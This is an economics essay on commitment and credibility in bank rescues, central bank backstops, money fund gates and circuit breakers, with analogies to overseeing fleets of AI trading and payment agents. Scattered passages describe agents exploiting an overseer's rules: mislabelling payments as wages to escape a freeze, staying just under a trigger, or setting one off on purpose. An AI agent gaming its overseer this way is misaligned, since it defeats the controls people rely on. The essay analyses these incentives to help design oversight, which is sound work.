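An overseer that deals with the same agents repeatedly has something to lose by backing down. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) worked out how far this can take the place of a binding rule. In their model, inflation is costly, but inflation above what people expected brings a benefit, such as lower unemployment. The policymaker's cost in each period is

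(*a*/2) × *i*² − *b* × (*i* − *e*),

where *i* is inflation, *e* is the inflation people expected, *a* measures the harm from inflation and *b* the benefit of a surprise. A policymaker who takes expectations as given chooses an inflation rate of *b*/*a*. People can work this out, so they expect it, and the policymaker ends up with the inflation and no surprise. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 4, the outcomes are as follows.

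| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policymaker chooses freely | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| A binding rule requires zero inflation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The policymaker breaks a rule that people believed | 0 | 4 | −8 |

Breaking a rule that people believe saves 8 today. Barro and Gordon suppose that people then distrust the policymaker for one period, which costs 8 in that period, and afterwards trust it again. If a cost in the next period counts for 90 per cent of the same cost today, the punishment is worth 7.2. This is less than the gain from cheating, so a promise of zero inflation isn't credible. The lowest inflation rate that the policymaker can credibly promise is

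(*b*/*a*) × (1 − *q*) / (1 + *q*),

where *q* is the discount factor, 0.9 in this case. The rate comes to about 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.5 it would be 1.3. A patient policymaker can therefore promise something close to the ideal and keep the promise, while an impatient one has to settle for a promise closer to what it would have done anyway.

The same reasoning applies to the fleet of purchasing agents, although the numbers here are not Barro and Gordon's. Suppose that no software forces the company to carry out its threat, and that the agents believe the threat until they see the company let a violation pass. When an agent tests the threat, halting the fleet costs the company 10 and keeps the agents in line. Backing down costs 6, plus another 6 on every later day that the agents don't believe the threat. If their disbelief lasts one day, the company will halt the fleet only if its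 discount factor is above two thirds. If they never believe the threat again, the discount factor only has to be above 0.4. A company that expects to run the fleet for years, and so cares about tomorrow almost as much as today, easily meets either condition.

Reputation does less to hold an overseer to its announced rule when the stakes are unusually high. If a halt on the busiest day of the year would cost 100, the company would let the violation pass even if it then lost its agents' respect for a week. Agents that can recognise such a day know they won't be halted. Barro and Gordon's policymaker is likewise most tempted to break its word in wars and recessions, when surprise inflation is worth most.

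It also fails if everyone knows when the relationship will end. If the company will retire the fleet on a known date, it has no reputation to protect on the last day, so the agents will overspend then whatever it did before. It therefore has no reputation to protect on the day before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Barro and Gordon acknowledge that a known end point would undo their result. They also have no satisfactory way to determine how long people's distrust lasts, although the rest of their analysis depends on it.

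Where a reputation works, it leads to fewer needless interventions than automatic software because the company can ignore false alarms. But the agents must be able to see that an alarm was false, or they will conclude that the company has backed down. Barro and Gordon discuss a similar problem in which events outside the policymaker's control also affect inflation, so people will sometimes lose trust in a policymaker who kept their word. A secret rule makes this worse. An agent that has never seen the rule can count how often the overseer acts, but when the overseer doesn't act, the agent can't tell whether it ignored a violation or the rule allowed the behaviour.

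An overseer may nevertheless gain by hiding how much it loses from a halt. Suppose agents gain 3 from overspending and lose 5 if they are halted. They will not overspend if they think there is more than a 60 per cent chance that the company loses little from a halt. A company that loses a lot then has a reason to halt the fleet the first few times agents overspend, so that they believe it loses little. Barro and Gordon point to models of this type, in which people learn about a policymaker's preferences from its actions and the policymaker takes this into account. The agents in these models still have to know which response to expect from a determined overseer, so this is an argument for publishing the rule but not what the overseer loses by applying it.

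### A freeze that comes too late

Diamond's bank with 100 depositors could rule out a run by announcing that it would pay 25 people and then close its counters until its assets matured. In *Bank Runs and Institutions*, Ennis and Keister (2009) show that once a run had begun, a well-meaning authority typically would not freeze all the remaining deposits, because this would seriously harm some of the people shut out. It would allow more withdrawals, which would strain the bank further. Depositors who anticipate these withdrawals have more reason to join the run. So a freeze that would prevent runs if everyone were certain of it can fail because people expect the authority to delay it.

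In Diamond's example, 25 of a bank's 100 depositors really need their money. If all 100 rush to the bank and reach the counter in random order, the first 25 served will include only about 6 of the people in need. Closing at that point would shut out the other 19, so officials will want to delay closing and keep paying.

If people expect the freeze to come only after 60 payments of 1.28, the bank will have 23.2 left, which will grow to 46.4, or 1.16 for each of the 40 people still unpaid. That is less than the 1.28 paid to those at the front of the queue, so it makes sense to run. If people expect the freeze after 50 payments, those who wait get 1.44 each and have no reason to hurry. The dividing line is just above 56 payments, so the authority can delay the freeze somewhat and its promise will still prevent a run.

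An overseer that threatens to freeze all AI payment agents has the same difficulty, and it grows with the number of innocent customers who would be unable to pay their bills. The overseer could exempt wages and hospital payments in advance. The freeze would then do less harm, so the threat would be easier to believe, but agents would have a new reason to falsely label other payments as wages.

### Rescue by lottery

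Central banks usually want banks to believe that no rescue is coming, so that they are careful, but when a large bank is about to fail, the central bank would rather save it. Many central banks have responded with *constructive ambiguity*, deliberate vagueness about whether or how they will act.

*Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity* (Freixas, 1999) offers a theoretical defence of being vague about bank rescues, based on their costs and benefits. If the authority can't commit to a policy, it rescues a failing bank whenever that is better than closing it. Vagueness then achieves nothing, because banks can make the same calculation, predict the decision, and choose their funding to get the most out of a possible rescue.

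If the authority can commit to a policy, the best one depends on the bank. It should always rescue a bank whose failure would do enough damage to society. For other banks, it should in effect run a lottery among those that keep their uninsured debt low, saving some and letting the rest fail. Freixas finds that this lottery always beats never rescuing any bank. If it matters that lenders monitor the bank, the authority may instead require a high level of uninsured debt to give them a reason to do so.

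An invented example shows why a lottery can work. A trading firm's AI agent can follow a safe strategy that earns 5, or a risky one that is equally likely to earn 16 or lose 12. The risky strategy earns the firm 2 on average if the overseer never covers the losses, and 8 if it always does. If the overseer covers them with probability *r*, the average is 2 + 6 × *r*, which is less than 5 as long as *r* is below a half. An agent that knows the chance of rescue is 40 per cent therefore sticks to the safe strategy. If the firm gets into trouble for some unrelated reason, the overseer can still save it two times in five. Refusing every rescue would make the agent just as careful, but the firm would get no help with unrelated trouble.

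But a lottery needs commitment as much as any other rule does. Once the firm is failing, the overseer will prefer one of the two outcomes, and it will want to ignore the draw if the other comes up. If it makes the draw in private, no one will know whether it did. A later model, *A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity*, also arrives at a lottery, because never rescuing a bank isn't credible and always rescuing it encourages risk. The bank responds by holding more capital than the minimum unless capital is too expensive. However, both models assume that the authority can stick to the lottery. An authority that can't bring itself to refuse a rescue under a fixed rule may be no better at refusing one when the draw requires it.

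Agents can also estimate the odds from what the overseer has done before. Freixas cites a sample of 104 failing banks, collected by Charles Goodhart and Dirk Schoenmaker, in which the authorities rescued 73. A trading agent that went by this record would put its chance of rescue at 70 per cent and choose the risky strategy, which would then be worth 6.2. To keep such an agent careful, the overseer would have to refuse rescues more often, not just stay silent about its policy. Freixas also doubts the usual argument for secrecy, that banks would exploit an announced policy, because banks that form rational expectations allow for the policy whether or not anyone announces it.

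### An overseer that can't tell how bad things are

An overseer's own uncertainty can also discipline agents. Nosal and Ordoñez (2016) observe in *Uncertainty as commitment* that when a first bank gets into trouble, the government often doesn't know whether the others are in trouble too. If they are healthy, one of them can take over the failing bank without public money, so it may be worth waiting to find out. If the government waits, the first bank fails in the meantime. No bank wants to be first, so each tries to stay a little safer than its rivals.

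In an earlier working paper, Nosal and Ordoñez (2013) describe an example with two banks. The numbers used here are illustrative and meet their conditions. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that exactly one bank will need money to finish its project, and a 40 per cent chance that both will. Society gains 2 from a project that a healthy bank takes over, but only 1 from a project saved with taxpayers' money, because raising taxes has its own costs. The government can't limit its help to the bank in trouble, so if only one needs money, the other collects it too and society loses 1.

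The bank with less cash shows signs of trouble first. When it does, there is a 57 per cent chance that the other bank is also in trouble. An immediate rescue is worth 2 if both are in trouble and nothing if only one is, or 1.14 on average. If the government waits and both are in trouble, it loses the first project but saves the second, which is worth 1. If it waits and only one is in trouble, it gets the private takeover, which is worth 2. Waiting is worth 1.43 on average, so the government waits.

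Because the banks know this, each tries to hold more cash than the other. If both hold half of the cash they might need, a bank gains 0.3 at almost no cost by holding slightly more, because it will no longer be the one that fails while the government waits. Each keeps raising its holdings above the other's until both have enough cash to need no rescue. The government gets the same result as if it had committed never to rescue anyone, although it would in fact have rescued the second bank.

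The banks in this model predict the government's behaviour perfectly, so the government isn't being vague and could publish its whole plan without losing anything. The banks hold back because the government has a real reason to wait, and Nosal and Ordoñez identify several situations in which that reason disappears. If one bank is too large for the others to take over, the government has to rescue it straight away, and smaller banks are safe as long as they are slightly more careful than the large one. The effect is also weaker when banks insure one another against individual losses, because the time at which a bank runs out of cash then helps the government tell a local problem from a general one. When luck also affects how much cash each bank has, the banks still hold back, but less than they would if the government could commit.

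AI agents could easily create the same conditions. If they all run on the same model, one failure suggests the rest will follow. In the example, once the government puts the chance of a general problem above two thirds, it rescues the first bank immediately and the banks hold no cash. An overseer with a live view of every agent would know at once whether a problem was general, so better monitoring could remove a reason for agents to be careful. Waiting also makes sense only if the overseer learns something from the first failure before the others occur, which is doubtful in a crisis that lasts minutes.

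### Odds that agents know and odds that they don't

Many economists model constructive ambiguity as a lottery with known odds. Vinogradov (2010), in *Destructive Effects of Constructive Ambiguity in Risky Times*, objects that people don't know the odds when an authority announces nothing. If an overseer randomises and announces a 40 per cent chance of rescue, agents know the odds but not the outcome. If it is vague instead, they also have to guess the odds, and they may guess differently even when they have the same information.

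In Vinogradov's model, people lend to banks, which make a risky investment. Suppose the investment gains 20 per cent with a probability of 0.7 and loses 20 per cent otherwise, so that it earns 8 per cent on average, while a safe asset earns 2 per cent. If the banks bear their own losses, they can afford to pay depositors at most 8 per cent. Depositors who know that there is an even chance of rescue will ask for 5.9 per cent, and the investment goes ahead. If they don't know the chance and plan for the worst case, no rescue, they ask for 11.4 per cent. The banks can't pay this, so everyone holds the safe asset.

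Bankers may fear the rescue that depositors hope for, because managers often lose their jobs when the state rescues a bank. Vagueness then makes each side cautious about a different outcome, and they may be unable to agree on an interest rate.

Vinogradov recommends making the odds of a rescue known, for example by tying rescues to a published economic indicator whose behaviour everyone understands. The indicator would act as a public lottery, and the authority would find it hard to cheat. But the indicator would have to settle only after the agents had acted. If it moved slowly, they could check whether a rescue was coming before deciding how much risk to take.

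Banks in Vinogradov's model don't take too much risk, so the model includes the damage from vagueness but not the caution that vagueness is supposed to produce. *Bailout Uncertainty in a Microfounded General Equilibrium Model of the Financial System* includes both. An unexpected rise in uncertainty about rescues increases interest rates and defaults, and can stop lending altogether. But when there is little uncertainty beforehand, people borrow more, which leaves the economy more exposed if uncertainty rises later. An overseer that has always been vague may therefore do less damage than one that makes its agents feel safe and then stops explaining what it will do.

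The deeper problem with both vagueness and lotteries is that doubt about a rescue affects everybody, including people who ought to stay calm. Vinogradov notes that in Diamond and Dybvig's model, a chance of rescue can prevent a run if it is at least as large as the ratio of the early payment to the late one. In Diamond's example, with payments of 1.28 and 1.813, this is about 71 per cent. But the trading agent gambles whenever the chance of rescue is above 50 per cent. If the same odds applied to a bank's depositors and to whoever chose its investments, no single figure would prevent both runs and gambling. Odds below 50 per cent would leave the bank open to runs, odds above 71 per cent would encourage gambling, and odds in between would do both.

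The overseer can avoid this by publishing a firm guarantee for the customers whose money the agents hold, while giving the firms that run the agents only a known, smaller chance of rescue, or none. Customers with a firm guarantee will monitor the agents less, so the overseer has to monitor the agents more closely itself.

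## What happened when central banks announced what they would do

Central banks have combined firm promises and vagueness in several ways. In 2012 the European Central Bank (ECB) offered to buy the bonds of governments in trouble. It published the conditions but not when it would act. Ten years later it added a second bond-buying scheme with looser conditions. The Swiss National Bank (SNB) was more exact in 2011, when it published a minimum price for the euro and promised to defend it, without setting an end date.

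| Scheme | What the bank published | What it left open | Did it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB, Outright Monetary Transactions, 2012 | Conditions for governments, which bonds, no limit on size | When to start and stop | Never |
| ECB, Transmission Protection Instrument, 2022 | Purpose, criteria, which bonds, no limit on size | Which market signs count, when to start and stop | Not by late October 2026 |
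| SNB, floor under the euro, 2011 to 2015 | The price, no limit on size | When the floor would end | Yes, on a large scale |

### Bonds that the ECB never had to buy

Lenders can run on a government much as depositors run on a bank. Suppose a government owes 100, has to borrow the whole sum again this year, and can spare 5 a year for interest. It can pay if lenders trust it and ask for 3 per cent, but not if they fear a default and ask for 7 per cent, so whichever they expect comes true. In the summer of 2012 investors had fears of this kind about Spain and Italy, and some expected the euro to break up.

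In late July 2012, Mario Draghi, then the ECB's president, said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. The ECB outlined a plan on 2 August and published the details on 6 September in *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012). A government would first have to enter a rescue programme with the euro countries' bailout fund and accept strict economic conditions. The ECB could then buy that government's bonds from investors, mainly bonds with one to three years left to run, with no set limit on the amount. It would stop once the purchases had achieved their aim, or if the government broke the conditions.

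The ECB also said that it would accept the same treatment as other creditors if a government failed to pay. This less conspicuous term matters a good deal for whether such a promise calms lenders. For example, a government might owe 100, with 40 of that held by the ECB, and be able to repay only 60. If the ECB were paid first, it would get its 40 back and the private lenders would share the other 20, or 33 per cent of what they were owed. If all creditors ranked equally, they would each get 60 per cent. With the ECB first in line, every purchase would leave the remaining lenders worse off and give them a reason to sell before the others did, so the backstop might have started the run it was supposed to stop.

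The ECB kept the decision to start, continue or suspend purchases "in full discretion", so a government could meet every published condition and still not be sure of help. It named no interest rate at which it would step in, so traders could not work out how far they could push a bond's price before the ECB acted. The scheme also discouraged governments from provoking a rescue to get cheap loans, because they would have had to enter a rescue programme and give up some control of their budgets.

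No government applied and the ECB bought nothing, as in the model where a promise that is believed never has to be carried out. But calm after an announcement is weak evidence that the announcement caused it. In June, for example, European governments had agreed to lend Spain up to 100 billion euros for its banks, and *On the Credibility of the Euro/Swiss Franc Floor* (Hertrich and Zimmermann, 2015) finds that confidence on the Swiss currency market recovered strongly after that decision. Anyone who only compared the spring of 2012 with the following winter would attribute the effect of the Spanish loan to the ECB as well.

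Economists try to get round this with an event study, which looks only at how prices moved around the announcement. Carlo Altavilla, Domenico Giannone and Michele Lenza did one in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements*. According to Lim (2014), a World Bank economist who discussed their paper at a conference, they estimated separately how each of three ECB announcements moved the yields (the interest rates that investors earn) on two-year and ten-year government bonds. They did this once in the classical way and once with controls for a large set of surprises in economic data, since yields may also move because, say, unemployment figures were better than expected. They then used a statistical model to compare the economy's path with and without the announcements.

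A narrower window makes it less likely that something else moved the price, but an event study measures only what surprised investors. If they already expected the September details after the July speech, the change in September understates the effect of those details. Nobody can observe a world without the announcements, so the comparison with that world depends on the model's forecast of it.

Even a perfect measurement of the fall in yields would not show what caused it. Investors may have stopped fearing that other investors would sell, which is the explanation that matters for this kind of rule. They may instead have thought a default no less likely but expected the ECB to cover their losses if one came. Or they may have taken the announcement as a sign that the stronger euro countries had decided to keep the weaker ones in the euro. In that last case, a similar promise from an overseer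 without any governments behind it would do much less. Markets stayed calm although the ECB bought no bonds, which is some evidence against the idea that investors were just waiting for a large buyer, but it does not show which of the other explanations is right.

### A trigger that depends on a judgement

In July 2022, while raising interest rates, the ECB added the Transmission Protection Instrument, or TPI. The ECB sets one policy for all euro countries, but that policy reaches firms and households partly through each country's bond market, so a panic about one country's bonds would make borrowing there more expensive than the ECB intended. According to the ECB's *The Transmission Protection Instrument* (2022), the bank can respond to "unwarranted, disorderly market dynamics" by buying bonds with one to ten years left to run, again with no limit fixed in advance.

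A government doesn't have to enter a rescue programme to qualify. The ECB considers whether it complies with the EU's budget rules, has no severe economic imbalances that it has failed to correct, has sustainable debt, and follows sound policies. These criteria are only "an input" into the decision, and the ECB can adjust them as circumstances change. In a research note, BNP Paribas quoted the ECB as saying that it would decide on eligibility "in sovereignty". Officials anonymously told the news service MNI that a majority on the ECB's council would be enough, that the council would choose its market indicators case by case, and that trouble caused by irresponsible budgets would not qualify. So investors learned more about how the ECB meant to use its discretion, but from leaks rather than the published terms.

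There are good reasons to leave the trigger vague. Governments and bondholders could have gamed a fixed threshold, such as a yield 2 percentage points above Germany's. The ECB also wants to act when investors run from a sound government but not when they run from an unsound one. Yields rise in both cases, so no market price can be used to tell them apart.

The drawback of this approach is that investors will read the ECB's view of the country into its decision, as they would with any response chosen on the spot. A refusal in the middle of a crisis could therefore make the crisis worse. The problem is worse when purchases end, since the ECB may stop because it has concluded that "persistent tensions are due to country fundamentals". That announcement would be especially damaging for a government that needs to borrow the following week. The ECB would know this beforehand, so it might keep buying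 for longer than its criteria justified.

France put the TPI under strain in the autumn of 2026. When the ECB met in September, France paid 0.92 percentage points more than Germany to borrow for ten years. By late October the gap was 1.67 points, according to EconoTimes' *French Bond Premium Over Germany Reaches 167 Basis Points Before ECB Decision* (2026). The rise took the gap to a 15-year high, and Reuters' *French debt risk premium reaches euro zone sovereign crisis levels* (2026) attributed it to street protests and worries about public finances.

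Officials did not encourage hopes of a rescue. On 1 October, Bentzien's *EZB/Nagel* (2026) reported that Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, had said the ECB would use the TPI only for reasons of monetary policy. Five days later the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said that the turmoil was not yet serious enough to consider using it, and that France was relying on budget cuts to avoid reaching that point, according to APA's *Frankreich derzeit kein Fall für ein EZB-Notprogramm* (2026). Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, made clear that the French government had to take the first steps, according to Euronews' *Could France's bond turmoil force the ECB's hand?* (2026).

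The TPI didn't stop the gap from widening by three quarters of a point within weeks, but it is harder to say whether it failed. If investors had good reason to worry about French debt, the published terms gave them no reason to expect help, and the gap should have widened. On 18 November, Bentzien (2026) reported in *EZB* that the ECB had said the gap reflected how investors saw the risk. But the ECB had reason to say this whether or not it was true, because calling the rise unwarranted would have come close to promising to buy bonds. The trigger is so loose that nobody outside the bank can easily show that it should have acted and didn't.

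In *How the ECB Will Help France*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) argues that the criteria scarcely matter, because the ECB will certainly rescue France if things get bad enough and will invent a new scheme if the TPI doesn't fit. Brooks points out that the TPI dropped the strict conditions of 2012 after Italy and Spain objected. This is another example of the time consistency problem. Even if a rescue is certain, though, it may come too late to steady prices now. An investor who expects the ECB to step in when the gap reaches 3 points can still lose money as it widens from 1 point to 3.

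### A floor under the euro

The Swiss rule left much less to judgement. Investors had been buying francs as a safe place for their money, which made Swiss goods more expensive abroad. On 6 September 2011 the Swiss National Bank said it would not let the euro fall below 1.20 francs and would buy unlimited amounts of foreign currency to prevent it. Anyone could tell from the exchange rate when the bank was committed to buying.

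Unlike the ECB in 2012, the SNB had to spend money to keep its promise, and doubt about the promise made it spend more. Jermann (2016), in *Financial Markets' Views about the Euro-Swiss Franc Floor*, explains that investors who suspect a floor won't last move their money into the country while the central bank still pays the higher price for foreign currency. Jermann estimates that in the second quarter of 2012, when the SNB was buying heavily, a euro would have been worth only about 1 franc without the floor. Someone who sold a million euros to the SNB then got 1.2 million francs instead of about 1 million. Far fewer investors would have sold for this reason if everyone had believed the floor would last.

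The prices of options on the euro give a measure of this doubt. A put option gives its owner the right to sell euros at a fixed price, say 1.16 francs, within the next few months. If everyone were certain that the SNB would keep paying 1.20, the right to sell at 1.16 would be worthless. These options always had a positive price while the floor was in place, so at least some investors thought the SNB might abandon it.

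Turning that price into a probability requires a model. Suppose the option to sell at 1.16 costs 0.01 francs. Investors might see a 10 per cent chance of the euro falling to 1.06, since a tenth of the 0.10 gain is 0.01, or they might see a 25 per cent chance of a fall to 1.12. In the two main studies of the floor, Hertrich and Zimmermann assume that investors expected the SNB to lower the floor and then defend it without fail, while Jermann assumes that they expected it to give up the floor altogether. Both studies used options with three months to run, but their estimates of the chance that the floor would break within that time differ widely.

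| Period | Hertrich and Zimmermann | Jermann |
|---|---|---|
| First months, late 2011 | 50%, falling below 40% | often above 25% |
| Middle of 2012 | about 50% | about 10% |
| Late 2012 | about 35% | about 25% |
| Summer of 2014 | between 0 and 30% | about 5% |
| Last months, to January 2015 | about 50% | about 20% |

These figures combine what investors believed with what they would pay to avoid a loss, so they may overstate the doubt, though Hertrich and Zimmermann think the difference is small for currencies. A larger problem is that the studies disagree about the direction of change as well as the level. Hertrich and Zimmermann find that the floor became more credible in September 2012. They credit the ECB, because the odds of a break dropped sharply after it published the details of its bond scheme, and not after Draghi's speech in July. That would be good evidence for publishing detailed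 terms as well as a general promise. But in Jermann's estimates, the floor gained credibility in the middle of 2012 and became less credible later that year. Jermann suggests that the mid-year gain came from the SNB's heavy buying, which convinced investors that it meant what it said. The ECB's details may have mattered a great deal for Spain and Italy, but we can't tell from the Swiss figures.

Even the years when the floor looked solid don't clearly show that investors trusted the SNB. The euro rose well above 1.20 francs in January 2013, and an option to sell euros at a price below the floor is cheap when the exchange rate is far above it, even if investors have little trust in the central bank. Jermann also finds that from late 2012 until the middle of 2014 the euro would usually have traded close to 1.20 even without the floor. The SNB had little to do in those months, so investors learned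 little about whether it would still buy euros without limit under pressure.

Hertrich and Zimmermann also compared options of different lengths. When the chance of a break within one month was practically zero, the chance of one within twelve months did not fall much below 30 per cent. Investors trusted the price to hold for the coming weeks but not for the coming year, roughly as one would expect when a central bank publishes the price and leaves the end date open.

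### Why the end had to be a surprise

In the autumn of 2014, investors had a visible reason to doubt that the floor would last. Swiss citizens were due to vote on 30 November on a proposal to make the SNB hold a fifth of its assets in gold and never sell any of it. The SNB could hardly have kept the floor under these rules, because gold earns no interest and every purchase of euros would have required more gold. Jermann's estimate of the chance that the floor would survive for three months fell from over 95 per cent in early August to around 75 per cent in mid-October. A poll then showed a small lead for the proposal. In November another poll showed a majority against it, and the estimate climbed back to about 90 per cent before voters rejected the proposal.

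Less than seven weeks later, on 15 January 2015, the SNB dropped the floor of its own accord, and the franc shot up. If Hertrich and Zimmermann are right about the odds, option prices had given some warning, but on their reading investors expected a new floor at about 1.15, not the end of the policy. By Jermann's estimates, the exit surprised most of the market.

The SNB's president said that anyone leaving such a policy has "to take the market by surprise". If the SNB had announced in December that the floor would end in a month, and investors had expected the euro to fall to 1 franc, they would have gained 0.20 francs at the SNB's expense on every euro they sold to it before the deadline. They would have sold as many as they could, and the SNB had promised to buy them all. Publishing the end date at the very beginning would only have moved the rush to the last weeks of the policy.

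An overseer that promises to buy or pay without limit can therefore publish the trigger and the response, but it can't announce an end to the promise while people can still use it. Agents know this too. The SNB would have given the same assurances whether it planned to keep the floor or drop it the next morning. Investors therefore learned very little from its repeated assurances in the last months, and Hertrich and Zimmermann find that options traders discounted them.

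An overseer of AI agents would face this problem with a backstop but much less with a sanction. If a marketplace announces that it will stop expelling agents for price fixing on 1 March, sellers may wait until March to fix prices, but they gain nothing by hurrying. An overseer that offers a backstop can limit how much each agent may claim, which makes the final rush of claims smaller but weakens the protection. It could also promise to honour claims only for losses that arise before a closing date, if it can tell when a loss arose.

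### Which of these advantages carry over to AI agents

The ECB and the SNB could each promise to spend unlimited amounts because they create the money they would spend. The SNB was holding its currency down, so it paid with francs. A central bank that wants to hold its currency up has to pay with dollars or other foreign money, and speculators know that this can run out. A private exchange or AI company that offers a guarantee has the same weakness, because it can pay only from its reserves.

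A company that controls the platform can stop a million agents almost as easily as one, so its threat to halt them has no such limit. But the SNB gave up its floor without ever running out of francs, and a company may likewise abandon a halt if it loses too much work. An overseer may also have less control over agents than a central bank has over its currency. The SNB's actions affect everyone who trades francs, but an agent halted on one platform may be able to carry on at another.

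Other overseers can change how believable an announcement is. Hertrich and Zimmermann link the SNB's loss of credibility after August 2014 to a speech in which Draghi hinted at unusual measures to raise inflation in the euro area. The link is tentative but plausible, because such measures could weaken the euro and force the SNB to buy more euros. Similarly, if one trading venue announces that it will slow AI agents down, the agents may crowd into another that has promised to buy from them.

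The central bank record is also very short. Jermann had 848 days of prices, but they all come from a single floor that ended once. The ECB's two schemes don't allow a fair comparison because the bank introduced them ten years apart in different conditions. An overseer of AI agents, unlike any central bank so far, can run thousands of copies of the same agents in a simulated market, tell half of them about the rule and compare the results. This would be a proper experiment if the agents behave in the simulation as they would with real money.

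People also remember the announcements that worked. Economists still study the ECB's 2012 promise because calm followed it, but a promise that nobody believed and that a central bank quietly replaced is easier to forget. Whether an announcement counts as a success also depends on when people judge it. An observer in August 2014 who had Jermann's estimate of 95 per cent would have counted the Swiss floor as a success. An overseer could guard against both problems by recording every rule it announces, and what it expects the rule to achieve, before it knows the outcome.

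Reputation is the advantage a new overseer is most likely to lack. Hertrich and Zimmermann think the ECB's existing reputation partly explains the response to its terms. An overseer without that reputation could start with small commitments it is able to keep, and let agents see it keep them. Jermann thinks the SNB gained some credibility this way in 2012.

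## Published triggers that brought on the harm or paid for it

The Swiss National Bank had to end its floor by surprise, because investors who knew the date would have rushed to sell before it. A published trigger can start the same kind of rush if agents can see that it is approaching and expect to lose from the response. Agents can also exploit a trigger by stopping just short of it, or by setting it off on purpose to get the response.

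Rushing to get out benefits an agent if it can still leave before the response begins and expects to lose more from being caught than from leaving early, even if it has no influence over the trigger. Staying just short of the trigger benefits an agent if the trigger depends on something it controls closely, such as its own size or prices, and if it would lose more by crossing the line than it would gain on the other side. Setting off the response benefits an agent if it can do so, alone or with others, and would gain more from the response than it loses by triggering it.

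When agents rush, the trigger goes off more often, which an overseer will notice. Agents that stay just short of the trigger never set it off, so an overseer that only counts its interventions might conclude that the rule is working.

### The 30 per cent line in money market funds

A money market fund takes in cash that companies and households can withdraw on any day, and lends it out for short periods. Prime funds lend mostly to banks and companies. After investors rushed to withdraw from prime funds in 2008, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) introduced new rules. From October 2016, a prime fund could stop withdrawals for up to ten business days, or charge a fee of up to 2 per cent on them, once its weekly liquid assets fell below 30 per cent of its total assets. Weekly liquid assets are mainly cash, government debt and loans that fall due within a week. Each fund had to publish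 its figure every day, so investors knew the trigger, the possible responses and how close the fund was to the trigger, but not whether the fund would act.

Kara Stein, an SEC commissioner, warned in 2014 that investors would rush to leave as a gate became more likely. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a prime fund pays 0.3 percentage points a year more than a fund that holds only government debt. An investor who switches to the government fund for two weeks gives up about 0.01 per cent, while one who stays risks a fee of 2 per cent. It is therefore better to leave if the chance of a fee is above about 0.6 per cent.

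Each withdrawal also moves the fund closer to the line. If a fund starts with 40 per cent in liquid assets and uses them to pay investors who leave, it reaches the line once they have withdrawn about 14 per cent of its money. A fund that starts at 35 per cent reaches it after they withdraw about 7 per cent.

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, found that prime funds for institutional investors lost about 30 per cent of their assets between 9 and 20 March 2020, when the pandemic reached financial markets. In the month before, a fund's share of liquid assets had made no difference to its withdrawals. During those two weeks, a fund whose share was 6.5 percentage points lower lost an extra 0.9 per cent of its assets a day, about a third of the average daily outflow. The effect was a third stronger among funds with less than 40 per cent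 of their assets in liquid form than among those with more than 50 per cent.

Two comparisons suggest that investors were reacting to the rule, not simply avoiding funds that were short of cash. Funds also published their daily liquid assets, the share they could turn into cash overnight, which should have mattered at least as much to anyone worried about getting money out quickly. But no gate or fee depended on this figure, and it did not predict withdrawals. Li and colleagues also found that in the run of 2008, before the rule existed, the link between weekly liquid assets and withdrawals was only about a seventh as strong. This comparison is less convincing because investors in 2008 had no official weekly figure to watch.

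The rule's overall damage is harder to estimate. Prime funds also lost about 30 per cent of their assets in two weeks in 2008, when there were no gates, so investors would probably have run in 2020 without the rule. There is stronger evidence that the rule drove them out of the funds nearest the threshold. Only one fund crossed it, and that fund imposed neither a gate nor a fee. Its investors had rushed out to avoid measures it never took, so keeping those measures discretionary did not prevent the rush.

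The Federal Reserve ended the run by lending to banks that bought assets from the funds. It announced the loans on 18 March, but investors withdrew another 11 per cent before lending started on 23 March. The first version of the scheme left out certificates of deposit, one of prime funds' main holdings, and Li and colleagues suggest that doubts about what the scheme would cover may explain why the run did not stop sooner. Once lending started, daily flows improved by about 1.5 percentage points, and by more at funds with few liquid assets. Similar offshore funds that could not use the scheme recovered more slowly.

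In 2023 the SEC abolished the gates and removed the link between fees and liquid assets. It had concluded that the link gave investors a reason to leave early and discouraged funds from using the assets they held for emergencies. It also raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets from 30 to 50 per cent.

### Two closures in four days

Chinese shares fell by 45 per cent in the summer of 2015. To prevent another crash, the regulator introduced a circuit breaker on 1 January 2016 that would automatically halt the whole stock market. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the main index moved 5 per cent from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent.

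*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports that the index was down 5 per cent at 1.12 p.m. and 7 per cent at 1.33 p.m. on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and reached the same two triggers at 9.42 and 9.58 a.m. on 7 January. Investors could therefore trade for less than a quarter of an hour on 7 January. The regulator suspended the rule from the next morning. According to SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, the regulator said the rule was not the main reason for the slump but had a "magnet effect", drawing investors to sell as the index neared a threshold.

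Something similar had happened in the United States on 27 October 1997, when a fall of 350 points in the Dow Jones index triggered a 30-minute halt and a fall of 550 points then closed the market for the day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by US exchanges and trading firms, describes the view at the time that these triggers were too low and too close together. The threat of closing for the day may also have added to the selling after the first halt.

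| Halts | First trigger | Second trigger | From reopening to the second trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | about 4.5% | about 7% | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | under 7 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | about 1 minute |
| US, four days in March 2020 | 7% | 13% | not reached |

When Chinese trading resumed after the first halt, investors knew that a further fall of 2 percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day, which gave them a strong reason to sell at once. But they had other reasons to sell too, because the yuan was falling that week and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

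### Why a halt can make prices fall before it starts

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) shows how a halt could cause this without any panic. In the paper's model, two groups of investors disagree about what shares will be worth, and the optimists borrow to buy more. While the market is open, the price is an average of the two groups' views, weighted by their wealth.

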